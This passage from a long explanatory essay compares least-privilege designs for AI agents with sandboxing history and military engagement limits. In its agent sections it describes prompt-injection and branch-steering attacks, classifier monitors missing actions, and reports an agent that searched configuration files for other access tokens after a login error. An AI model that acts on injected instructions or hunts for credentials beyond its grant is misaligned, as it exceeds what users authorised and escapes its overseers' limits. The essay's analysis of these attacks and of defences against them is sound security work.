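The planning model can handle some possibilities by writing a branch for each. FIDES can similarly have the second model choose from a fixed list, such as scheduling a meeting or forwarding an email. But Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most failures came from committing to a plan before seeing the data. In some cases a sub-agent returned data for nearby dates when it could not find the requested ones, and the main agent's program continued without accounting for the difference. The planning model must also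 be given the exact format of each tool's output in advance, since it writes code to process output it has not seen.

Adding more branches brings back some of the danger. When the task was to read a file and follow its instructions, CaMeL's planning model once wrote a program with a branch for every tool, with the file's contents determining which branch ran. With policies turned off, an attacker who controlled the file could use any tool, even though the file never changed the program.

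Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen need plans with many branches to handle pop-ups, errors and unfamiliar pages. An attacker can manipulate which branch the program takes, which *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls branch steering. For example, a fake button can make the model misread the screen, so that the program takes a harmful branch already in the plan.

Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes 11 researchers who openly accept this limit. Their designs deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. This may matter little to a company that processes thousands of similar invoices, but it matters more to someone who wants a general assistant.

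Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, estimate that using two models roughly doubles the number of model calls. They also expect a large organisation with hundreds of tools to have duplicated and inconsistent policies. They suggest full checks only for irreversible or externally visible actions, a quick confirmation for changes within the user's own files, and a basic check for reading public data. This would reduce the number of questions.

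### False data in an allowed flow

Labels show where data came from and where it may go, but not whether it is true. In the Bob example, an attacker who can edit the notes could change the document name instead of the address. If Bob were allowed to read that other document, the policy would let the email through and he would receive the wrong file.

Costa and colleagues describe a user who asks for a summary of three emails, one of which contains an instruction for the second model to write an empty summary. FIDES sends the empty summary to the right person, as its policy permits. A stricter policy could require the message itself to come from trusted data, but then the agent could never summarise a stranger's email. A false summary can also affect what people do. Tallam and Miller describe a document with a hidden instruction for the reader to forward a file to an outside address. If the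 instruction reaches the summary, an employee may follow it.

Both successful attacks on Randori were of this kind. The user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request. The planning model had endorsed the file because the task required it. Turning endorsement off blocks this attack, but it also blocks every genuine payment of that type. Garby and colleagues point out that much the same few cases remained unsolved in four separately developed systems, including CaMeL and FIDES, and they regard these cases as the limit of what information-flow control can do.

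*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) likewise leaves open how to check the meaning of free-form text inside an otherwise valid request. For payments, a list of approved accounts like ScopeGate's would not stop a false bill that named a real supplier but the wrong amount. To catch that, somebody would have to compare the bill with what the company had ordered.

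## What happened when systems tried to grant narrow permissions

Most designs for limiting agents are too new to have much of a track record, but engineers have tried for decades to give ordinary programs narrow permissions. Some of these attempts lasted, and others ended when users or maintainers switched them off.

### Dividing OpenSSH in two

OpenSSH lets people log in to a computer over a network. Its server once ran entirely with superuser privileges, which let a program do anything on a Unix computer, so an error almost anywhere in the code could give an attacker control of the whole machine. *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) describes how the three researchers split the server to prevent this.

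For each connection, the server now starts two processes, one of which is a monitor that keeps superuser privileges. The other process runs without them, has file access limited to an empty directory, and handles everything that arrives from the network. When it needs something done that requires more privilege, such as checking a password, it sends a request to the monitor. The monitor accepts only a short list of requests, which changes as the login proceeds, and shuts down if it receives any other. The unprivileged process can request a signature made with the server's private key, but it never receives the key. Once the user has logged in, that process gets only the user's own privileges.

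The split changed about 950 of 44,000 lines and added roughly 3,000. Afterwards, 67.7% of the code, including outside libraries, ran without special privileges. Provos and his co-authors estimated from this that two thirds of future errors would give an attacker no extra privileges. Their estimate assumes errors are spread evenly through the code, which is only a rough guess.

OpenSSH's privilege separation would have contained the damage from three earlier flaws that had let attackers become superuser. One was in a compression library, so no review of OpenSSH's own code could have found it. The separation also contained the damage from two flaws discovered after the work was done. With it, an uncompressed login took 0.774 seconds instead of 0.767. According to OpenSSH's notes, the separation is now mandatory.

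People who knew the code decided where to divide it, and users had nothing to configure. Someone logging in would not notice the change.

### Six ways to sandbox a browser

A browser has to process code and images from any website its user visits. ImperialViolet's *Sandboxing on Linux* (2008) explains that the Chromium browser needed confinement because its renderer, which turns a web page into what appears on the screen, is so large that exploitable errors are likely. Chromium already ran roughly one renderer per tab, each in its own process, so its engineers could try to confine each one.

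Every operating system offered them different tools. *A Taste of Capsicum* compares six mechanisms that people used to sandbox Chromium, as they stood around 2010:

| Mechanism | Lines of code | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Windows access control lists** | 22,350 | no protection for network connections or many USB sticks |
| **Linux chroot** | 600 | restricts files but not the network |
| **Mac OS X Sandbox** | 560 | broad permissions |
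| **SELinux** | 200 | all renderers share one broad policy |
| **Linux seccomp** | 11,300 | the renderer can still read any file |
| **Capsicum on FreeBSD** | 100 | none of the above |

The Windows version was so long because access control lists separate users, while Chromium needed to separate programs belonging to the same user. Chromium's engineers in effect ran each renderer as an anonymous user with almost no access. This blocked many legitimate requests, so most of the 22,350 lines went into a trusted process that checked those requests and carried them out for the renderer.

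Seccomp, by contrast, was too strict for Chromium's renderer. It blocked everything except reading and writing files that were already open, and exiting. So Chromium added a trusted helper to perform other operations, but the helper's rules let the renderer read any file.

Capsicum's own designers made this comparison, and their 100 lines relied on Chromium's engineers having already split the browser. The general point still seems right, because *A comparison of Unix sandboxing techniques* also found that the most successful sandboxes built with older tools needed relatively small changes, while less successful ones required thousands of lines.

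Programs that nobody had already split into parts were harder to confine. Capsicum's designers confined tcpdump, which displays network traffic, with about ten lines of code. They then found that it could still read what the user typed and could no longer open the files it used to look up computer names. The compression program gzip needed 409 new lines, 16% more code. The new version seemed surprisingly fast at first, but only because it didn't pass the user's compression setting to the sandbox. The designers say the largest problem with Capsicum and similar systems is the difficulty of programming this way. By 2020, the developers of CloudABI, a stricter environment based on Capsicum, had abandoned it for lack of interest.

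Agents have an advantage here, because their tool calls already pass through an ordinary program that can enforce limits.

### Java's Security Manager

Java's Security Manager tried to enforce limits inside a single program. It began as a sandbox for applets, small programs that ran in web pages. Applets could not reach the user's files or network, while code already on the computer could do anything. Java 1.2 then applied least privilege to all code by requiring users to grant each part of a program the specific permissions it needed.

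Hardly anyone granted narrow permissions. OpenJDK's *JEP 411* (2021), the proposal to deprecate Java's Security Manager, gives several reasons, one of which is that a developer could not restrict just one thing. To let a program read files only from a certain directory, the developer also had to work out and grant every other permission the program needed, or the Security Manager would block the operations that required them.

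The Security Manager also checked the permissions of all the code that had led to an operation. This protected against confused deputies, because an applet could not get a trusted library to open a file that the applet could not open itself. But an application then needed every permission its libraries used, even if its own code never used them. Library developers could avoid this by following complex rules that most had no interest in learning. The easiest solution was to grant `AllPermission`, which defeated the purpose. The checks were also slow, so Java left them off by default.

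The maintainers had to support the system anyway. According to OpenJDK's *JEP 486*, more than 1,000 methods in Java's libraries had to check permissions, and more than 1,200 had to raise their own privileges temporarily. Even getting the local time required raised privileges, because Java had to read its time-zone file for programs that could not read files. Some permissions also allowed a series of operations that were safe individually but unsafe together.

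Meanwhile, the threats had changed. Browsers no longer ran applets, and the Security Manager could not address 19 of the 25 weaknesses that a 2020 industry list ranked most dangerous. Most current attacks use malicious data, which a program may mishandle while staying within its permissions. Few applications enabled the Security Manager, and most of those granted their code all permissions. In 2021, Java began warning that the Security Manager would be removed, and there was hardly any discussion of the warnings in OpenJDK. Java 24 disabled it in March 2025, as Oracle's *The Security Manager Is Permanently Disabled* explains.

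Firmstone's *Why JEP 411 Will Have a Negative Impact on Java Security* objected on the grounds of least privilege. OpenJDK recommends confining the whole Java program from outside, for example in a container. This is simpler, but a container cannot give one library less access than the code around it, so Java lost that ability. The loss was small in practice because so few people had used it.

Agent developers could repeat this mistake by requiring a complete list of permissions before anything works. If the list is hard to write and a single setting allows everything, many people will use that setting.

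### SELinux on desktops and phones

SELinux, which the US National Security Agency originally developed, limits what programs can do from within the Linux kernel. It labels programs and resources, and a policy defines which actions programs may take on which resources. Many people turned it off on desktop computers.

Nobody knows exactly how many users turned SELinux off. Fedora, a version of Linux, collected statistics from its users' computers. In early 2008 these showed SELinux enabled on only 46.7%, but Morris (2008), in *SELinux smolt stats*, doubted the number. Among computers running Fedora 8, which had reported the setting from the start, the figure was 94%. That December, Anderson (2008), in *SElinux on upgraded machines*, found it enabled on 85.5% of computers and enforcing its rules on 75.7%. Wade (2010), who worked at Red Hat, Fedora's sponsor, wrote that 33% of users turned it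 off. These counts are too inconsistent to show a trend, but even in the December figures, more than 25,000 computers lacked a protection that Fedora had switched on by default.

Haley (2006) quotes a mailing-list message that gives some reasons people turned SELinux off. Some had heard that this would fix a problem, and believed it had worked even when the real cause was a configuration error they had also corrected. Others had installed software that conflicted with SELinux.

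Writing a new policy was harder than working under an existing one. In *Empowering End Users to Confine Their Own Applications*, Schreuders, McGill and Payne (2011) asked 39 people to confine the Opera web browser using SELinux, AppArmor and FBAC-LSM. AppArmor is a simpler alternative to SELinux that lists the files each program may use, and FBAC-LSM is the researchers' own design.

| | Created an enforced policy | Policy enforced and browser still ran |
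|---|---|---|
| **SELinux** | 7 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| **AppArmor** | 25 of 38 | 14 of 38 |
| **FBAC-LSM** | 35 of 39 | 34 of 39 |

Seven of the virtual machines with SELinux froze at start-up, apparently because of rules the participants had written.

AppArmor can watch a program run and suggest rules for the user to review, based on what the program does. Some study participants clicked "Allow" as fast as they could, which is particularly risky with a malicious program because the suggested rules can include ones that allow its harmful actions. With FBAC-LSM, the user says what kind of program it is, such as a web browser or a game, and the system fills in most of the details. When participants confined a game that secretly tried to do harm, their AppArmor policies left it access to an average of 14.5 sensitive resources, compared with 6 under their FBAC-LSM policies.

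The researchers were testing their own system, and only 10 of the 32 FBAC-LSM policies for the game let it save high scores. Still, describing a program's purpose was clearly easier for these users than judging a list of files. The AppArmor result is also a warning about setting an agent's permissions from a log of its past actions. If the agent followed an injected instruction while the log was being recorded, the new permissions may allow what the attacker wanted.

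SELinux has lasted on Android phones. It has enforced rules for everything on the phone since Android 5, with more than 60 separate domains, according to the Android Open Source Project. The project's *9.7. Security Features* requires manufacturers to keep every domain in enforcing mode and bars them from changing certain prohibitions. *Honey I Shrunk The Attack Surface* (Kralevich, 2017) lists kernel flaws that these restrictions kept attackers from reaching, including one that could otherwise have given an app full control of the phone. Engineers are still tightening the rules. In December, Google (2025) described restricting access to the graphics processor, with testing and refinement before enforcement.

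The desktop and the phone used the same mechanism, but on the phone, Google and the manufacturers write the policy for software they know well. An ordinary user never sees the policy and cannot easily turn it off.

### Permissions that nobody needs

Android also has permissions that app developers request and users grant, and these have a much worse record. In 2011, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, analysed 940 apps and found that about a third requested permissions they did not need. The developers seemed to be trying to follow least privilege, but poor documentation often misled them. At the time, Android listed an app's permissions when the user installed it. In a 2012 study by Felt and other colleagues, 17% of participants paid attention to the list, and only 3% of people surveyed online correctly answered all three questions about what permissions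 meant.

Excess permissions are even more common on servers. Parkinson and colleagues cite Microsoft's 2023 finding that the user and program accounts it studied across several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions. They also cite a 2022 study of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated jobs that test or publish code), which found that 99.8% had more permissions than they needed.

The 1% figure probably exaggerates the problem, since an administrator may need a permission only in an emergency, and Microsoft has an incentive to overstate it because it sells products for managing permissions. The GitHub figure is so close to 100% that most developers had probably kept the default settings. Excess permissions tend to remain once granted, because most are never used and nobody notices them.

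Agents show the same pattern. As the previous sections described, connectors for ChatGPT and Claude requested more access than their tools needed, and many models chose an administrator's tool when an ordinary one would do. Christodorescu and colleagues examined 11 attacks on agents and found violations of least privilege in at least four, including attacks on Microsoft Copilot and the coding agent Devin. Failures to control information flow were more common, so removing excess permissions would have helped with only some of these attacks.

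An agent may also need different permissions for its next task. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that it is safe to clear the agent's context before working out the new permissions, but the agent then forgets everything it has learned. If the agent keeps its context, any attacker's text in it may influence which permissions the agent gets.

### Approving an agent's actions one at a time

An owner can also start with few permissions and approve actions as they come up. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked its user before running a command or changing a file. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of these prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026).

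Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. Anthropic got better evidence from an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did a coding exercise without being told what it was measuring. It replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6% of testers refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, but about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. Real users may be more careful because their own code is at risk, but that would not explain why refusals fell as the session went on.

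Many users had stopped reading permission prompts. In June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let Claude Code run certain commands without asking. Five percent allowed any command, and another 43% allowed anything run through a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts turned off.

People did pay attention when asked to approve a whole plan. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval. Many who rejected a plan probably disliked its approach rather than worried about security, but they had at least read it.

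Anthropic's response was "auto mode", in which a second language model, the classifier, takes over most approvals. Read-only tools and edits inside the project folder don't need its approval. For other actions, the classifier first makes a quick decision that errs on the side of blocking, then reconsiders anything it flagged. It is given the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read, so an attacker cannot easily influence it with text on a web page. A blocked agent is supposed to look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to step in.

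In March, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. Asking an agent to "clean up" a pull request, for example, does not authorise it to overwrite the pull request's history.

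Results were more favourable in the August experiment, where the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

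Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. This is little evidence of how much the classifier helped, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded when the same models ran without it. The attacks had been designed against an older model and were apparently too weak to test the newer ones.

Auto mode is probably safer than prompts that people approve without reading, but it does not narrow the agent's permissions. If the classifier wrongly approves a command, the command runs with whatever access the agent has. Parkinson and colleagues also note that attackers can subvert monitors that are themselves language models.

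Claude Code's sandbox limits which files and network addresses commands can reach. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that this had reduced permission prompts by 84% in its own use, since the agent doesn't have to ask about actions that stay inside the limits. Anthropic calls the sandbox safe but hard to maintain, because someone has to configure it for each new use, and anything that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation.

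In one of Anthropic's own incidents, an agent that ran into a login error started searching configuration files for other access tokens, much as the agent at PocketOS apparently did. The classifier has to recognise that this search is improper, while a sandbox that hides those files would stop it without that judgement. The two work well together, with a sandbox enforcing the limits that the owner can set in advance and a classifier checking actions within them.

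### Choosing a file as the grant

User-driven access control avoids permission prompts by treating something the user already does as permission. The upload button on a web page works this way. The page cannot look through the user's files. When the user clicks the button, the browser displays them, and the page receives only the file the user picks. Few people would think of picking a file as a security decision, but it gives the page exactly the access it needs.

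Franziska Roesner and colleagues extended the idea in 2012 to resources such as cameras and location. The operating system draws the camera button inside the app, so a click on it shows that the user wants to take a picture, and the app gets camera access for that purpose. The Cambridge Computer Laboratory, where researchers worked on Capsicum, describes a similar "PowerBox" that gives sandboxed programs capabilities based on what the user does.

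This suits the start of an agent's task, because a user who attaches a report or opens a coding agent in a folder has already shown what the agent should work on. Auto mode relies on that choice when it lets the agent edit files in the project folder without a check.

A file picker helps less when the agent needs another file partway through a task. The program around the agent can open the picker, but the user then has to judge whether the request makes sense, much as with a permission prompt. The user must at least choose a particular file, so they can't grant access by clicking "Allow" without reading.

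### From need to know to need to share

Narrow permissions can also do harm by keeping information from people who need it. The 9/11 Commission concluded in 2004 that US agencies had failed to combine what they each knew. It criticised the need-to-know rule for assuming that someone can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. An analyst who doesn't know that a report exists cannot ask for it. The commission wanted agencies to share much more.

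Agencies shared secret information widely, and some large leaks followed. The State Department made many of its diplomatic cables available on a secret network that the military also used. In 2010, Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks more than 250,000 of them. Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, leaked a large collection of its documents in 2013. In 2023, the FBI arrested Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guard member who worked on computer systems, for posting secret documents in an online chat group.

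Wider sharing explains the Manning leak better than it explains the Snowden and Teixeira leaks. Snowden and Teixeira both had technical jobs, and people who maintain computers often have broad access whatever the sharing policy. Nobody knows how many attacks wider sharing prevented, so these leaks do not prove that it was a mistake.

Manning's case suggests limiting quantity as a compromise. An analyst might reasonably need to read any of the cables, but probably not to copy a quarter of a million. A limit like the risk tokens that JASON proposed in the same year as the commission's report could have left the cables open to analysts while making it much harder to take them all. The same kind of limit would suit an agent that answers questions from a company's whole archive.

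### Bernstein's objection

In 2007, Daniel Bernstein, who wrote the mail server qmail, called the principle of least privilege fundamentally wrong. He argued that minimising privilege may reduce the damage from some security holes but almost never fixes them. He thought it better to minimise the trusted computing base, the parts of a system that must work correctly for the system to be secure.

A program can have few permissions and still require the user's trust. Suppose a browser uses a separate program to look up the addresses of websites. The program may be unable to read any of the user's files, but an error in it could still send the user to a fake bank site. By contrast, a program that can only convert one image into pixels needs very little trust, because the worst it can do is produce the wrong picture.

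OpenSSH is a good counterexample to part of this argument. Splitting the server contained several of its flaws, including some that nobody had found yet, though it did not fix them. The split also left only about a third of the code running with superuser privileges, so in this case limiting damage and reducing privileged code went together. Limiting damage is worthwhile as long as programmers keep making mistakes.

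The objection is also weaker against least authority than against minimal permissions. The address program has few permissions but a lot of authority, because it controls where the user's traffic goes. A designer who tries to minimise everything the program can cause will notice the same problem Bernstein did.

Java's Security Manager supports Bernstein's side better. To restrict other code, Java's maintainers had to add permission checks and privilege changes in thousands of places in the libraries, any of which could contain an error. OpenJDK expects removing this code to improve security by giving maintainers more time for other protections.

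Bernstein's distinction is useful for agents because nobody can make a large language model small enough to check. Designers can only reduce how much depends on it. CaMeL does this by letting the model that reads untrusted text return values but not choose actions. Auto mode does the reverse by making the user's protection depend on a second model. Christodorescu and colleagues doubt that anyone can build provable defences on such an unpredictable component.

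### Where narrow permissions lasted

Narrow permissions lasted where engineers who knew the software chose them, tested them and enabled them by default. OpenSSH, Chromium's renderers and Android's system programs do much the same job for every user, so one team could work out the limits for millions of people. The limits were also easy to enforce because they applied at the boundary between two processes or in the operating system. Users rarely had to deal with a blocked action, and on Android even the manufacturers could not turn the rules off.

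When users or developers had to write detailed policies or answer the same question many times a day, they tended to grant broader permissions over time or turn the checks off. Most were trying to get their work done, and granting everything was the quickest way to do it.

An agent with one fixed job can meet these conditions because its developer can choose and test its permissions once. For a general assistant, the most promising approach is probably to sandbox it by default, grant further permissions through actions the user takes anyway, such as attaching a file, and ask for approval only in the few cases where people will actually read the request.

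## Whether military engagement bounds follow the same principle

Saltzer and Schroeder took two of their illustrations, need-to-know and the two-key nuclear weapon, from military practice. Armed forces also set engagement bounds, which are limits on the area, time, target type and conditions within which a weapon or crew may fire without further approval. These bounds look a lot like the restrictions on an agent's token, but the two are not necessarily the same idea.

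### Kill boxes and weapons control status

In US doctrine, a kill box is a block of space in which forces can attack for a set period without further coordination with the headquarters that set it up. A "blue" kill box lets aircraft attack surface targets. A "purple" one also lets artillery fire into the same space, with planners keeping the shells and the aircraft apart. Without a kill box, a pilot who finds a target may first have to check that no friendly troops are nearby and that no shells are about to cross the flight path. When the headquarters sets up a kill box, it settles those questions in advance for everyone who uses it.

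A kill box does not allow crews to attack everything inside it. They must still identify each target and follow the rules of engagement, the standing orders on when they may use force. If a commander draws a no-fire area around a hospital inside the box, that area takes priority.

Air defence crews work under a weapons control status, which a commander sets at one of three levels:

- *Weapons hold*: fire only in self-defence or on a formal order.
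- *Weapons tight*: fire only at targets identified as hostile.
- *Weapons free*: fire at any target not identified as friendly.

The commander can set different levels for different areas and threats, such as "free" for ballistic missiles and "tight" for aircraft. The choice matters most for unidentified aircraft, which a battery may shoot down at weapons free but must leave alone at weapons tight unless they attack.

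### Rules written before the attack

A missile flying just above the sea can hit a ship within about a minute of appearing over the horizon, so navies make some decisions in advance. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy developed, can find and shoot at incoming missiles by itself. Sari (2026) notes that guns of this kind entered service in the early 1980s and that more than twenty other countries have adopted Phalanx. Militaries have so far used automated weapons mainly against targets such as missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians.

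Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the first US policy on autonomous weapons, describes a more flexible system in *Army of None* (2018). Aegis, which controls the radars and missiles on many US warships, follows "doctrine statements", rules that the crew writes and tests beforehand. A rule might cover any radar track within a certain range, above a certain speed and below a certain height. In most modes, a person must act before Aegis launches a missile. In the most automatic mode, Aegis fires at whatever matches the rules unless somebody stops it. The crew also has a physical key that disables the weapons in hardware, regardless of the software.

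### Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) makes such limits a design requirement. Testing must give enough confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements "within a timeframe and geographic area" consistent with what its commander and operator intended, and within other relevant constraints. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get more operator input before continuing.

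The directive calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. Substantial changes to the intended targets or operating environment require new approvals. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against materiel targets, such as incoming missiles, do not need this review, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive it for urgent military need.

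The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, found unchanged from the earlier version. War on the Rocks notes that the directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each use of force. People often take it to be stricter than this.

As of March 2026, the January 2023 text was the latest revision (Congressional Research Service, 2026). In June, a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that (CSIS, *Defining Autonomy*). The aim, according to Small Wars Journal (2026), is to make sure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command and "operational authorities". The update was still pending in late July (Tan, 2026, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*). The deadline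 fell in early September, so a newer text may have changed some of this wording.

### The Red Cross proposals and the UN talks

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, proposed that states ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can predict. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations in which forces may use them.

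The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the GGE on LAWS, a UN group of government experts, has since included much of this. It asks states to make a weapon's effects predictable and controllable, including by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements it can carry out on its own. Other clauses cover who can change these limits and how to switch the weapon off. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript.

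In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC objected that by that summer the draft no longer restricted autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. The ICRC gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. A tank is much less likely to change status this way. The ICRC also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons triggered by the presence of people, because it found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which they would not risk hitting civilians, or soldiers who were wounded or surrendering.

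In November, the 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to develop rules within two years. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, and the agreement leaves open whether the rules will be binding, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). For now, states have discussed the limits in the experts' text but do not have to follow them.

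### A loitering munition beside a scoped token

A loitering munition flies over an area, looks for a target and then crashes into it. Israel's Harpy, for example, searches for the signals of air-defence radars. Suppose a commander sends out a munition of this kind on the same afternoon that a programmer gives a coding agent a restricted token:

| | Agent's token | Loitering munition |
|---|---|---|
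| **Where** | repository A | a square 10 km across |
| **What** | issues | two listed types of military radar |
| **Action** | read | attack once |
| **When** | before 15:00 | 14:20 to 15:00 |
| **Otherwise** | the site refuses the request | the munition disarms and crashes in an empty area |

Written like this, the two grants are nearly identical. Each row removes something the holder could otherwise do, and all the restrictions must hold at once, as with the caveats in a macaroon. The commander could narrow the grant by shrinking the square or removing one type of radar from the list.

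The two systems check each row differently. When the agent requests an issue, the site checks whether the repository's name exactly matches the one in the token, and it checks the time on its own clock. The munition has to estimate its position from satellite signals, which an enemy can jam or fake, and work out whether a radar signal comes from a listed radar. The site also blocks an agent without permission from opening a private repository, whatever error the agent makes, whereas a civilian radar has no way to block a munition that has misidentified it as military.

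The table below compares the mechanisms on five criteria. The entries for "ship's automatic mode" assume a system like Aegis, and those for "searching munition" assume the example above.

| | Denies by default | Fits the task | Tied to a designated object | Checked by something the subject can't alter | Can be withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scoped token** | yes | roughly | yes, by exact name | yes | yes, sometimes late |
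| **Kill box** | outside the box | roughly | no | no | by radio |
| **Weapons tight** | yes, except self-defence | partly | after identification | no | by radio |
| **Weapons free** | no | by area and threat | no | no | by radio |
| **Ship's automatic mode** | yes | yes, if the rules are narrow | no | partly | yes, until launch |
| **Searching munition** | yes | yes | no | partly | only with a working link |

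### Denial by default

Weapons hold and weapons tight both forbid firing by default, and so does the law of war. The 1977 additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and the Pentagon's law of war manual has contained a similar presumption since 2023.

Planners call a kill box a permissive measure, but every grant of access is permissive, and a grant is compatible with fail-safe defaults if everything outside it stays closed. A token that allows reading one repository meets this condition, and so does a kill box. Crews must still coordinate their fire outside the kill box. Inside it, they are exempt only from the duty to coordinate and must still identify what they attack.

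Weapons free is an exception. It replaces a list of permitted targets with a list of prohibited ones, which contains only aircraft identified as friendly. Saltzer and Schroeder objected to such lists because a missing prohibition is easy to overlook. Here the missing entry might be a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder, and the crew might not find out until after they had fired.

Commanders choose weapons free anyway because holding fire can also kill people. An air defence battery that wrongly holds fire may let a missile through to the people it protects, whereas a file server that wrongly refuses a request usually causes a delay and a complaint. The Department of Defense recognises this in its definition of failure. It explains that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, not getting the lowest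 possible risk "by never engaging targets".

Fail-safe defaults work best when refusal is the safe outcome. Holding fire may not be safe at sea when missiles are approaching and no airliner is near. A weapons-free order for a small area and a short time is therefore easier to defend than its wording suggests, since the commander has denied permission to fire outside the area and judged that almost nothing inside it will be friendly. The order still reverses the default inside the area, where anything not identified as friendly may be fired on.

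### Fitting the bounds to the task

Military bounds most resemble least privilege in that commanders fit them to the task. The directive requires the time and area of an engagement to match what the commander and operator intend, and the experts' draft also limits the number of engagements. For example, a munition sent to attack radars in one valley does not need to search the next one.

The draft also prohibits using an autonomous weapon if its effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires, which covers more than the permission to strike. A munition with permission to hit one fuel truck may also have the authority, in the sense used for programs, to burn down the village where the truck is parked. A commander who limits only the target list makes the same mistake as an administrator who audits permissions but overlooks the build server.

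In other ways, kill boxes match least privilege less closely. US planners usually build them from a standard grid, whose cells measure half a degree on each side and divide into smaller squares. A common grid lets every unit find the same box quickly, but the box may be far larger than the attack requires. The main purpose of a kill box is also to keep friendly forces from hitting each other while they attack freely, rather than to minimize each force's freedom.

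The directive's standard is acceptable risk rather than the smallest set of permissions. This is closer to JASON's "tolerable maximum" for secret documents than to Saltzer and Schroeder's least set of privileges.

Limits on individual weapons can also fail to limit the total number of attacks. If fifty munitions are each allowed one attack in the same square, they can make fifty attacks there without any of them exceeding its limit, much like Mohammadi's fifty purchasing agents. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) lists swarms among the trends that could erode existing legal limits, along with looser limits on where autonomous weapons are used and against what targets.

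### Designating a target

The nearest thing to a capability in warfare may be a laser-guided bomb. The operator keeps a laser spot on the target and the bomb homes in on the spot, so pointing at the target and authorising the attack on it are almost one act. If the operator moves the spot, the bomb follows. (The directive does not apply to such weapons, because a person guides them.)

Semi-autonomous weapons keep some of this, since the operator selects the target. But with some "fire and forget" missiles, the seeker switches on only after launch and homes in on what it finds. The directive counts these missiles as semi-autonomous if tactics and procedures "maximize the probability" that the seeker can find only the targets the operator chose. An object reference identifies its target with certainty, so a program that uses a reference to Carol cannot reach Dave instead.

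The operator of a weapon that searches for its own targets supplies only a description of what to hit. In 1996, during an exercise in the Pacific, the Phalanx gun on a Japanese destroyer shot down an American A-6 aircraft that was towing a practice target. The crew ejected and survived. The gun was supposed to shoot at the practice target, but its radar did not distinguish the aircraft from any other object in the air.

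Participants in the UN talks also disagree about how specific a designation has to be. The December 2025 draft says that a weapon can still count as autonomous if a human operator sets "the parameters of the target(s)". At a later session, one delegation supported the ICRC in asking for the phrase "group of specific targets" in this part of the definition, according to a UN transcript. Choosing the features that a sensor should look for is closer to writing a search query than to designating a group that the operator can point to.

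Even people who have a particular object in mind can lose track of it. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. In a 2001 analysis of the data available to the crew, Craig Fisher and Bruce Kingma describe how the airliner's track number changed when two ships' systems combined their records. The system then gave the old number to an American aircraft far away. When the captain asked about the old number, he was told that the aircraft was descending, though the airliner was climbing. The number was a name that had come to refer to a different aircraft between one use and the next. This was only one of many errors that day, but it is the kind that capabilities prevent.

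Friendly military aircraft carry an IFF ("identification friend or foe") transponder that answers a coded challenge, and an enemy can't easily forge the answer without the right key. A correct answer protects the aircraft but doesn't authorize anyone to attack. The lack of an answer proves very little, since the aircraft may be hostile, civilian, or friendly with a fault. Under a weapons-free order, forces may still fire on an aircraft because it didn't answer.

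In the ICRC's bus example, the operator may correctly identify the bus as a military target, but it may no longer be one when the munition arrives. Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted reusing the result of an earlier access check for the same reason. A site can recheck an agent's token at each request, but a munition can recheck only what its sensors can detect, and they cannot tell who is on the bus or why. Restricting targets to objects that are military by nature is a sensible response because their status seldom changes.

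### Who enforces the bounds

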